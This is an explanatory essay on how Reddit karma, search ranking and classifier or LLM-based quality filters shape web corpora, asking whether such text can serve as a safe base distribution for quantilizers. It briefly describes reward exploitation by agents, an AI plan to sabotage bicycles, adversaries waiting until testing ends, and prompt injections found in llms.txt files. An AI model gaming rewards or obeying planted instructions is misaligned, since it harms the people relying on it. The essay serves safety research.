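# How upvote thresholds, search ranking and clicks shape web text before it becomes training data

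## Web corpora, base distributions and two kinds of optimization

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text, most of which comes from the web. They rarely collect the pages themselves and usually start from a crawl, an automatically collected copy of a large part of the web. Most corpora start from the public crawl made by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation.

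AI safety researchers have also proposed that a model of this kind might approximate ordinary human behaviour and so supply reasonably safe actions for a more powerful system to choose from. The proposal assumes that web text is a fair enough sample of what people do, or at least of what they write. But developers filter crawls heavily, and even before pages are crawled, search engines, feeds and readers have favoured some over others, and writers have noticed which ones do well.

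### From a web page to a corpus

A hobbyist might write a page about mending a bicycle puncture, or a freelancer might write it for a bicycle shop that pays by the article. The freelancer may practise search-engine optimization (SEO), which means writing and arranging a page so that search engines rank it higher. A search engine then shows the page to people looking for help with punctures, or lists it so low that hardly anyone sees it. On a social platform, software called a recommender system similarly decides which items to show each user.

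Readers click, vote, share, comment, or leave after a few seconds, and platforms count most of these reactions. Reactions that can be measured are called engagement. The counts can influence what the platform shows next, and publishers also see them and commission more articles like the ones that did well.

A crawler then copies the page if it finds it. A crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links to other pages, so it can easily miss a page that has no links pointing to it. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites) in two weeks of that month. About a third of the addresses were new to it. Some sites are missing because their owners told the crawler to stay away, and Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received.

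To build a corpus, developers pool many of these monthly copies and then discard most of the text. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for nearly every step in building an English corpus at the Chinese company Meituan from twelve years of crawls.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | | 184.9 |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 41.4 |
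| Address blacklist | Spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| Hand-written rules | Garbled, very short or malformed pages | 34.2 |
| Model-based filter | Pages with low scores for writing, coherence, completeness or safety | 23.2 |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages whose wording largely overlaps | 8.0 |
| Semantic deduplication | Pages from one template; repeat copies with small changes | 6.4 |

About 15% of the unique documents remained after the last step in the table. From these the team drew a final sample of 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), favouring documents with high scores for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, and giving some weight to variety. To produce the scores, the team had GPT-4o, an earlier language model from OpenAI, label 500,000 documents, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its labels across the whole collection. The output of an existing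 language model therefore had a large influence on which text later models would be trained on.

How much web text survives filtering depends a good deal on rules that look like routine cleanup. Li and colleagues calculate that their hand-written rules would have kept 12.7 billion documents with conventional thresholds, instead of 34.2 billion. One conventional rule drops pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes mathematics as well as garbled text. Li and colleagues were arguing for their own looser rules, so readers might discount the comparison a little, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a similar finding. The Beam developers started with 97 billion unique documents and estimated that widely used filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of three technical domains: science and engineering, code, and mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stricter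 filtering sequence for the language model of the same name, in which heuristic steps removed 76% of a pool assembled from 104 crawls.

The filters also change the mix of subjects. In the Meituan pipeline, the model-based filter removed pages about games and pages from online communities at well above the average rate, mostly because the text was fragmentary or badly formed. People often write that way when chatting on forums, so a filter for well-formed prose will tend to reduce the share of casual conversation, whatever its designers think of the opinions in it.

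None of the steps in the table uses vote or click counts. Some corpora have used such counts directly. The best-known is OpenAI's WebText, which kept only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). In a pipeline like Meituan's, engagement can still affect the data before it is collected, by influencing what people write and which pages attract links.

In the last step, a model learns to predict the text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a trained model is a probability distribution over texts. Sampling from it produces text that resembles the corpus. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out that this kind of training also teaches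 models to imitate falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code.

### What a quantilizer does

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks an AI system for a plan to sell more bicycles. A system that searches for the plan with the highest expected sales might choose to sabotage every bicycle in town. The owner would hate this, but the stated goal covers only sales. Hidden cost is the harm an action causes that isn't included in the stated goal.

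A quantilizer is a system designed to make such choices unlikely. It starts from a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that its designers treat as acceptably safe. In this example, the base distribution is the plans that ordinary shopkeepers would come up with. The designers also choose a fraction q. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer in effect collects a thousand shopkeepers' plans, ranks them by expected sales, and picks one at random from the best hundred.

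Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantilizer chooses a with probability γ(a)/q if a lies in the top fraction q, and with probability zero if a lies below the cut. (An action that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability.) When q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always picking the highest-ranked action to which the base distribution gives nonzero probability.

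Suppose that one of the thousand plans is the sabotage plan, and that it ranks first. A maximizer restricted to these plans picks it every time. The quantilizer picks it once in a hundred, which is ten times as often as the shopkeepers would and the largest increase possible for any action when q = 0.1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates the same idea by noting that a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple is very likely fine.

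With different shopkeepers, the result could be completely different. Suppose a hundred of the thousand plans rely on a fake discount, and these plans sell so well that they fill the whole top tenth. Every plan the quantilizer can choose is then a fraud. Ranking the plans by sales doesn't help, because the frauds really do sell. Any protection has to come from the base distribution, and the designers must have reason to trust it before they start.

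### Why human behaviour, and then human text

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives one example of a base distribution: a set of actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them". Such a distribution is attractive because human behaviour already follows many restrictions that a designer would never think to write into a goal. In MIRI's example, a system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People trying to fight cancer don't do this, even without being told not to. MIRI acknowledged that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution.

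Human behaviour was at first only one example of a base distribution, but it has since become part of how people define quantilization. The reference entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the system as choosing from "a distribution of human-like actions". It also describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the reasoning more precise and then tests it. Carey argues that a good teacher may leave something out of the explicit instructions as long as the demonstrations show it. He collected human demonstrations of three simple computer tasks. He played 901 rounds of one himself, in which a car has to get out of a valley, and took 380 recordings of people playing another, a pinball game, from an existing dataset. Each task had a stated reward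 that an agent could exploit. For example, a pinball player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

In all three tasks, an agent trained only to maximize the stated reward exploited it and did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players in one task and somewhat worse in the other two.

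Carey's base distributions consisted of people doing the task in question, but no such data exists for tasks like curing cancer. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* starts from the problem that no one knows how to write down a trusted distribution explicitly, and suggests getting one from a language model. Developers would train the model on human writing, then prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and is about to explain how. Each sample would be one plan. Drawing about ten samples and keeping the best would approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

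Web text suits this plan because it is cheap and abundant, touches on almost any task, and comes from millions of people, which gives it more variety than one demonstrator could supply. The post itself raises the worry that the model might produce the plan of someone who merely thinks of himself as good. A reader replied that the main problem was probably that the training distribution might not be safe in the first place, rather than the statistical trade-off between safety and stronger filtering.

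This matters in practice because, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, developers of the leading language models of the time used a method closely related to quantilization. The developers first trained a model purely to predict text. They then trained it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the predictive model, which serves as the base distribution. The penalty, called KL divergence, grows when the new system favours actions to which the predictive model assigns very low probability.

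Cohen and colleagues distinguish the people one trusts from a model that predicts them. The trusted people might be randomly sampled humans, trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes one is worried about. Even if these people would never take a certain action, a model trained on their records gives it some small probability, because the records are not enough to rule it out. A system that takes the action at exactly that rate matches the model perfectly, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite. The problem is worst in situations unlike any in the records, where a sensible predictor has to give some probability to many possibilities and a reward-seeking system can exploit them.

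So a model can differ from the people even when the records are faithful. With web corpora, the records themselves may be unfaithful, in two quite different ways.

### Selection and adaptation

Ten people each write an article on mending a puncture, and a website keeps the two with the most votes and deletes the rest. This is selection among existing texts. Each remaining article was written before the vote and its wording is unchanged, but its share of the collection has risen from a tenth to half. Anyone who saved the other eight can restore the original collection.

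The ten authors then see which two articles the website kept. Both promised in the headline that the job takes four minutes. The other eight authors rewrite their articles to make the same promise, even those whose method takes half an hour. This is adaptation, in which writers change what they write as they learn what is rewarded. The collection now contains articles that nobody would have written without the vote, and removing the vote does not bring back the old ones.

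Measuring only selection can also miss adaptation. The natural measure of a filter's severity is its keep rate, the share of candidate texts that pass. In the first case, the keep rate was two in ten. If the website instead has a fixed passing mark and all ten rewritten articles reach it, the keep rate is ten in ten, and the filter appears to do nothing even though eight of the ten articles are different because of it.

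Adaptation can still be good for readers if the reward tracks something worth having and continues to do so once writers aim for it. If the two winners had stood out for their clear diagrams, the other eight writers might have added diagrams, and cyclists would be better off. *Embedded Agency* covers this problem under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. The paper distinguishes choosing by an imperfect measure from facing adversaries who respond to the measure. It notes that the second problem is harder to observe early on, partly because adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over. Web writers also respond to the measure, though few are adversaries.

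Some site owners now take the corpus itself into account. In 2025 Common Crawl told businesses that being in AI training data was becoming as important as search rankings had been, and in 2026 it published a free guide for search optimizers on staying in the crawl. Its July 2026 crawl contained 584,107 files named llms.txt, which site owners provide for language models to read. A plugin had generated two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. These files are good evidence that site owners are trying to reach AI systems, but not evidence of how much ordinary pages have changed as a result.

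On the web, selection and adaptation usually happen together, repeatedly. When the reward is an audience's attention, the combination is attention optimization, which can act on a page at almost every step between the writer and the model. Can a corpus with this history serve as a human base distribution, the trusted sample of ordinary human behaviour that a quantilizer needs? Or is it better understood as the product of attention optimization by people and algorithms?

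## The three-karma rule and how it spread to the whole crawl

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the language model it announced in 2019, on WebText, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit. Reddit users post links in topic communities called subreddits and vote each other's posts up or down. WebText contains the pages that the more popular links led to. Developers have mostly stopped building corpora this way, but the rule influenced later corpora because developers trained classifiers to find more pages like the ones Reddit users had approved.

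### How OpenAI built WebText

For *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted text on as many subjects as possible. They hoped a model would learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in prose, such as a news story that quotes a French sentence and then translates it. Common Crawl was easily large enough, but in their first experiments much of it was unintelligible. An earlier team had got its best results by keeping only the crawled documents most similar to its test questions. That works only if the developers know in advance what they want the model to do, which Radford and colleagues didn't want to assume. Paying people to read a whole crawl would have cost far too much.

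Reddit users had already done some of the reading for free. The steps were roughly these:

1. Collect every link from Reddit to an outside page that received at least 3 karma. This gave 45 million links.
2. Leave out links created after December 2017.
3. Download the pages and extract the main text, using two programs that separate an article from the menus and adverts around it.
4. Remove all Wikipedia pages. Many test sets draw on Wikipedia, so a model trained on it might already have seen the answers.
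5. Remove duplicates and clean up the rest with simple rules.

Slightly more than 8 million documents remained, or 40 GB of text. That is about 18% of the 45 million links, all of which had already passed the karma rule, so votes don't explain the loss. The paper doesn't report how many links had less than 3 karma, so the share of links that the rule kept for WebText is unknown.

Radford and colleagues called karma a heuristic indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The rule treats these qualities alike, so a joke with 3 karma gets in as easily as a lecture, and it doesn't test for accuracy. OpenAI wanted variety and readable prose, so it didn't need the pages to be a fair sample of what people write or do. Anyone who later treats WebText as a sample of human behaviour is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

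In the previous section's terms, the karma rule is selection. OpenAI applied it to votes people had cast years earlier for other reasons, so no one could have written a page to pass it. Some writers were surely trying to do well on Reddit, but that is adaptation to Reddit, and it would have affected the pages even if OpenAI had never used the votes.

### The copies

OpenAI published neither WebText nor the code that produced it. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, this prompted Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen to rebuild the corpus in public. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019) lists their steps. They took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, and discarded those not in English. They split each document into overlapping runs of five words, compared the runs, and removed documents whose similarity to another exceeded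 0.5. Finally, they dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens. The result, OpenWebText, has 8,013,769 documents, very close to the size of the original.

Its successor, OpenWebText2, extends the collection to April 2020 and to all languages. It also changes the rule by adding up the scores when several people posted the same link, so a page that three people posted with a score of 1 each would pass.

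OpenWebText2 is more useful than WebText for judging how strict the vote rule is, because its builders also released the pages that failed. The raw version, from which they removed only repeated addresses, has 69,547,149 documents. The filtered version has 17,103,059, about 25% as many, after both the score rule and the removal of near-duplicates. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 28% of OpenWebText2 documents were duplicates. If that share applies to pages that had already passed the score rule, about 24 million pages passed it, roughly a third of the raw collection. A rule that keeps a third of posted links is fairly mild. The larger cut comes earlier, because nobody posts the great majority of web pages on Reddit.

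Other developers applied the threshold to different kinds of text. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, used a three-vote rule for Reddit comments. The author of a comment sees its score and can write the next one accordingly. WebText's rule counted votes on links, which go to whoever posted the link, usually someone who didn't write the page. So a corpus of high-scoring comments is likely to contain more text adapted to win votes than a corpus of linked pages, even at the same threshold.

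Gao and colleagues used several such rules in the Pile, an 825 GiB English corpus assembled from 22 sources. They took code only from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a like), and said they were following WebText's example. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they took the top three answers to each question, provided each had at least three upvotes. In threads from the forum Hacker News, they followed whichever reply had drawn the most replies of its own. They described this as an easy way to get long conversations, but it also favours comments that provoke people to answer.

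### What three karma let in

OpenWebText includes the addresses of its pages, so researchers can see where the text came from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that the documents came from 311,000 sites, and that the top 1% of sites supplied 75% of them. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, about 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. Blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news were also common. Many of the links came from the most popular subreddits for politics and news. According to figures the paper cites, 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one.

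So the corpus is mostly professional writing that a fairly narrow group of readers picked out. The journalists who wrote it had to think about editors, style guides and, in many cases, audience figures. This already makes the corpus an imperfect guide to how ordinary shopkeepers would sell bicycles.

The rule also let in pages that few people would call high quality. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3% of the corpus, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined. (A quarantined subreddit is open only to people who specifically ask to enter.) OpenAI has not published the addresses of the pages in its own corpus, WebText, so the only way to trace them is to match their text against OpenWebText. Of the roughly 2.3 million WebText documents with a match, at least 63,000 were shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. These include at least 40,000 from r/The_Donald,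 a quarantined community of Donald Trump's supporters, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned. The true numbers are probably higher, since most of WebText has no match.

These figures are only indirect evidence of toxic text, because people on r/The_Donald also linked to ordinary news stories, and the same story might have appeared on a dozen other subreddits. An automatic classifier applied to the text itself rated 2.1% of OpenWebText documents as more likely toxic than not, and 4.3% of WebText documents, although OpenAI had blocked a list of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits. One earlier estimate put abusive or toxic material at between 0.1% and 3% of online content. OpenWebText looks normal by comparison and WebText somewhat worse, though toxicity classifiers make many mistakes and the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

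Part of the explanation is that karma depends on the people who visit the subreddit where someone posted the link. A link needs only a few more upvotes than downvotes from them to reach 3 karma, so a racist article can easily qualify on a racist subreddit. A low threshold therefore preserves much of the variety among communities, including the vicious ones. This is a problem for a designer who wants only safe behaviour, but it represents those communities more faithfully than a rule that kept only what all of Reddit liked.

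### From voted pages to pages nobody had voted on

By 2020, OpenAI needed far more text for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, than pages linked from Reddit could provide. It went back to Common Crawl and used WebText to clean it. The developers trained a simple classifier to tell positive examples (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books) from unfiltered crawl pages. The classifier scored each page between 0 and 1 based on which words it contained. A score near 1 meant that the page resembled the positive examples.

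A fixed cut-off would have removed every page below a certain score. OpenAI wanted to keep a few of the unusual ones, so it added chance. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. It kept the page if

draw > 1 − score.

The developers controlled the strictness with a parameter, α. In the version of the Pareto distribution that they used, a draw exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^−α. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives the chance that a page survives:

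P(keep) = (2 − score)^−α.

OpenAI set α to 9. The Pile later used the same method with α = 3, which gives very different results for middling pages.

| Classifier score | Chance of survival, α = 3 | Chance of survival, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

With α = 9, a page that the classifier finds completely unlike the positive examples still has about one chance in 500 of being kept. OpenAI picked this value so that the scores of the surviving pages would be distributed like the scores of WebText pages.

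The crawl shrank from 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7%, which matches these sizes. Removing near-duplicates took out only about a tenth of the data. The filtered crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training text, and an enlarged WebText supplied another 22%. During training, GPT-3 went through the enlarged WebText 2.9 times and the filtered crawl 0.44 times, so a typical page that Reddit users had voted for counted between six and seven times as much as a crawled page that only resembled one.

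For the Pile, Gao and colleagues used OpenWebText2 as the only source of positive examples. They had also tried using the whole Pile, but the scores did not discriminate well. Their filter kept 23.9% of pages at α = 3, and would have kept 6.0% at α = 9. They chose 3 because it produced the amount of text they needed, not because it marked a boundary between good and bad writing. Together, OpenWebText2, the filtered crawl, GitHub and Stack Exchange make up about 41% of the Pile by weight. Votes or stars influenced the selection of all this text, either directly or through the classifier.

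The classifier's negative examples were random crawl pages, not links that someone had posted on Reddit and other users had ignored. The classifier therefore learned whatever separates a typical linked page from a typical web page, such as the absence of spam and shop listings, the vocabulary of news, and the subjects that interest people on Reddit. Votes account for an unknown, probably small, part of this difference, since a third of posted links seem to reach the threshold anyway. A classifier trained to separate links above 3 karma from links below it would have isolated the effect of voting, and OpenWebText2's raw version contains the data to train one. GPT-3's filter also used Wikipedia and books as positive examples, which further dilutes Reddit's influence.

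### What happens when the filter gets stricter

If a classifier of this kind measured quality, stricter filtering would give better training data as long as the developers had enough text left. Gao, who also led the work on the Pile, tested this. He filtered Common Crawl with the Pile's classifier at six strengths, from α = 1, which discards 41% of documents, to α = 8, which discards 93%. He collected 40 GB of text at each strength, so he had to process more of the crawl for the stricter filters. He then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each set, using the same settings, and ran the same 13 tests of language and reasoning on every model.

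As filtering became heavier, average accuracy rose and then fell. Some tests were too hard or too noisy to show a trend. Most of the others followed the same pattern, though the turning point differed from test to test. On almost every test, the most heavily filtered model was not the best.

Gao's explanation is the statistical form of Goodhart's law. A page's score depends partly on its quality and partly on superficial features common in OpenWebText2. Among ordinary pages, the two go together fairly well. Superficial features play a larger part among the highest-scoring pages, because a page needs them to score that high. An old hobby site's clear guide to mending punctures might score lower than a mediocre news story about cycling because the news story uses vocabulary more typical of OpenWebText2.

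He then tested this directly. If the classifier favours good writing in general, a stricter filter should increase the share of pages that read like books, since junk pages look nothing like books, but if it favours pages like those in OpenWebText2, the share should fall. Gao trained another classifier to recognise book-like text and applied it to each filtered set. The share stayed about level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of pages resembling medical abstracts began to drop even earlier. Both shares dropped at a lower discard rate than accuracy on the related test did. For books, the gap was about 20 percentage points.

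The experiment covers one kind of classifier and one size of model, and Gao calls the Goodhart explanation speculative. The result on book-like pages matters more here, because a quantilizer's designer cares less about test scores than about which people and activities have disappeared from the data. Whole kinds of competent human writing began to disappear at filter strengths that developers have used. GPT-3's filter was stricter than any Gao tried, although the comparison is loose because the classifiers and the starting text differ.

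*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers an explanation for the rising part of the curve. It finds that filtering with a classifier improves test results because it removes bad pages, not because the remaining text is closer to the positive examples. When positive examples were plentiful, models trained on filtered text sometimes did better than models trained on the positive examples themselves. If this holds for the older filters too, most of the benefit came from removing junk that hardly anyone would miss from a sample of human behaviour. The narrowing towards one kind of writing would then be mostly a side effect, and a developer could avoid much of it by stopping the filtering earlier.

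### Whose writing the filter preferred

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing such a filter excludes. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description because OpenAI had not released it. Their positive examples were equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books, and their negative examples came from a 2019 crawl. The replica classified 91.7% of held-out text correctly.

The researchers needed writing of one general type by people in very different circumstances, so they used American high-school newspapers. Many schools publish these on the same website template, which made them easy to collect. The final set had 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools, with every state represented. The researchers compared the average score of each school's articles with census figures for its area.

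Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places got higher scores, and so did larger schools. Because these features tend to occur together, the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed. In an analysis of 968 schools, each of the following went with an increase of about one percentage point in the average score:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
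- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- twice the typical home value
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, though a school in a rich and educated city has all of them. Even together, the features explain only about 14% of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues also caution that their schools are not a random sample, since each had chosen the same website template. The poorest schools may have had no website.

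Subject matter had a much larger effect than geography. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. These results fit a filter whose positive examples include a lot of political and sports news.

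The bias against personal pronouns could matter for quantilizers. The plan in the previous section relies on a model writing as a person who explains how he is about to do something, and people usually explain such things in the first or second person. If filters remove more of this writing than of impersonal reports, the model is trained on fewer examples of what the plan needs it to imitate. The effect in this sample was small, and school opinion pieces are very different from instructions for mending a bicycle, so this is only a reason to check.

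Gururangan and colleagues then compared the scores with three ordinary standards of good writing, including factual reliability and literary merit. They scored 9,900 articles from news sources rated highly for factual reliability and 7,700 from sources with low ratings, and found no significant difference. Many articles from the low-rated sources scored very well. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and also lower than fan fiction.

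The last comparison used 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on which question the student answered. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored far higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel essays tended to draw on personal experience.

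The result on factual reliability deserves the most weight. The filter apparently didn't remove falsehoods, and a designer might have accepted training data that leans towards city newspapers if it had. Reddit users are only partly responsible, since two thirds of the positive examples came from Wikipedia and books. A classifier that uses only words and short phrases could hardly detect a false claim in well-written prose, whatever examples its developers gave it.

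### What open pipelines use now

WebText and its imitators date from around 2020. In 2024, DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project in which teams compete to build the best corpus from the same crawl, compared classifiers trained on different positive examples. It trained models with 7 billion parameters on the text each classifier selected and averaged their results over 22 tests. The average was 34.7 with OpenWebText2 as the positive examples, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's. A new set of positive examples gave the highest average, 41.0.

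Half of this new set also came from Reddit. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DCLM developers combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses, with questions and their highest-karma answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier then ranked every page in the crawl by its resemblance to these examples, and DCLM kept the top 10%.

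Karma still influenced the selection, but it now selected explanations instead of links. People who write ELI5 answers can see which ones do well, and popular answers tend to be short, friendly and confident. A classifier trained on them will favor the same style elsewhere in the crawl. That style could suit the purpose better than a news report's, since an explanation of how to do something is closer to a plan. But neither half of the training set is a sample of how people ordinarily behave, and machines wrote much of the set.

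Stricter filtering also helped within the range DCLM tested. The score rose from 38.7 when keeping the top 20% of pages to 39.8 with the top 15% and 41.0 with the top 10%. This doesn't refute Gao, because DCLM started from pages that had already been heavily cleaned, and its positive examples look more like test questions with answers. But it does show that the point where stricter filtering started to hurt in his tests doesn't apply to every filter. In a separate test with smaller models, the developers kept the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to a page and how well linked those are. This scored 26.1, against 27.5 with no quality filtering, so popularity among people who make links was apparently a poor guide to useful training text.

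Later projects have built on DCLM's recipe. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a language model for phones and similar devices, lists OpenHermes and ELI5 among the positive examples for its classifier, along with real teaching materials, artificial textbooks, selected web pages, and documents that a language model had scored above 4.

That last ingredient, a language model's rating, is now the more common basis for filtering. The Meituan corpus in the previous section relied on such ratings, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from 2024, has provided a template for many others:

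- For an Arabic corpus, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-72B rate 100,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
- *TBDFiltering* (2026) reused FineWeb-Edu's instructions to the rating model. Models trained on the filtered text did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection.
- *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model, describes a similar filter, and then goes a step further. Its developers took pages that fell just short of a high score and had them rephrased to raise their quality.

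The German example involves more than selection, because the page is changed to suit the filter, even though its original author may never learn that the filter exists. This resembles the adaptation of the ten puncture articles, except that here the developers do the rewriting.

Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, give one of the most detailed recent accounts of how such scores come about. They argue that a single score for "educational" hides too much, because a page can be lively and wrong, or correct and badly organised. They therefore showed pairs of excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked which was better on one criterion at a time. To cancel any preference for whichever excerpt came first, they used both orders. A smaller model then learned to give each text a score of its own, s, such that

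P(judge prefers text j to text i) = σ(s_j − s_i),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the larger the difference, the closer the probability gets to certainty. The small model agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on about 92% of new pairs. Scoring 322 million documents, all from a version of FineWeb-Edu, took 32 processors about three days.

Garrod and colleagues kept a FineWeb-Edu document only if it scored above the median on factual accuracy, pedagogical structure and "lesson engagement". This left 16.1% of a dataset that had already been filtered. Models trained on these documents averaged 39.0% on nine tests, compared with 38.1% for plain FineWeb-Edu. Each result comes from a single training run.

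For the third criterion, lesson engagement, a model predicts whether a learner would stay interested. It rewards relatable examples, an inviting tone and memorable images. The name is a little misleading, because other uses of "engagement" in this subject refer to readers' actual reactions, which this score doesn't include. The criterion still favours text that holds attention, and in a separate set of teaching materials it correlated strongly with suitability for young children. Lesson engagement scores barely correlated with FineWeb-Edu's older educational score (0.04), so adding the criterion introduces a preference that the earlier filter largely lacked.

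In one run of the experiment, the team mistakenly set a looser threshold for engagement and factual accuracy and a stricter one for structure. The resulting model scored 39.6%, better than the intended one. A single run can't show whether this preference helps, but the result doesn't support the idea that engaging prose is what makes the training data better.

A written criterion is easier to inspect and dispute than the karma rule, because anyone can read what Garrod and colleagues asked for, while nobody knows why a given link got its third upvote. The preferences of the judging model, GPT-4.1-mini, are harder to examine because OpenAI has not published the model's training data. Reddit votes also still influence these pipelines. In another run, Garrod and colleagues replaced half of their web text with text from DCLM, which uses a filter trained on high-karma ELI5 answers, and the resulting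 model had the best average on the four general tests.

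## What an upvote measures

A developer who filters pages by karma treats the score as readers' judgment of those pages. The score does carry some information about a page, but it also depends on how many people saw the post linking to it, what its title led them to expect, how the first few voters reacted, and sometimes on bought votes.

### How a post gets to 3 karma

A Reddit post starts with a score of 1 because Reddit counts an upvote from the person who posted it. WebText's threshold of 3 therefore required two more upvotes than downvotes from everyone else. A post with two upvotes and no downvotes from other users met the threshold, as did one with 1,002 upvotes and 1,000 downvotes.

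The score then helps to decide who sees the post. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula by which Reddit ranked posts within a subreddit in 2014:

log(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750.

The logarithm is to base 10, so early votes count far more than late ones. Going from 1 to 2 votes lifts a post as much as being almost four hours newer would, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 lifts it only as much as being about 20 seconds newer.

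Rank matters because people mostly look at the top of a list. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded what 309 signed-in Reddit users clicked and voted on over a year. The users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, and their activity fell sharply after the 25th, where the page ended. A post that gets no early votes soon sinks below newer ones, so most users never get to judge it.

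Reddit has also changed how it calculates scores. According to *Reddit upvotes and downvotes are about to be less fictional* (Robertson, 2016), in December 2016 Reddit dropped some old rules that masked scores and began recalculating the scores of earlier posts, many of which rose. Whether an old link had 3 karma could therefore depend on when someone looked.

### Posts that nobody noticed

Olson, in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, counted every post from August 2014. About 52% had a score of 1 or less, meaning they gained no net upvotes beyond the poster's own. The share was around 75% or higher between 2008 and 2010, then settled at about half. It stayed there as Reddit grew, apparently because new users added posts about as fast as they added votes.

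A post with a score of 2 also fails WebText's rule, so more than 52% of posts must have failed it that month. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) followed 93,019 posts from 2013 and 2014 and found that at least half ended with a score of 2 or lower. Both results are compatible with OpenWebText2's estimate that roughly a third of posted links reach the threshold.

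Many of the ignored posts were probably good. In a 2013 study of r/pics, a subreddit for pictures, Eric Gilbert found that about 52% of the links that became popular had gone unnoticed the first time someone posted them. The picture was the same each time, so something else made the difference. According to Nieman Lab, Gilbert's suggestions included the time of day, the poster's knowledge of Reddit's communities, and a better title on the second attempt.

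Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab that the site existed for its readers, not for the people submitting links, so it wasn't necessarily bad if something caught on only at the third attempt. That reasoning suits a website better than a corpus, because some pages get many more attempts than others. Suppose that each time someone posts a link, it has an independent 40% chance of reaching 3 karma. A hobbyist's guide posted once has a 40% chance of getting into the corpus, while a newspaper story posted in five subreddits has a 92% chance, even if voters like it no better. This may partly explain why large news sites supplied so much of OpenWebText.

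### What voters had looked at

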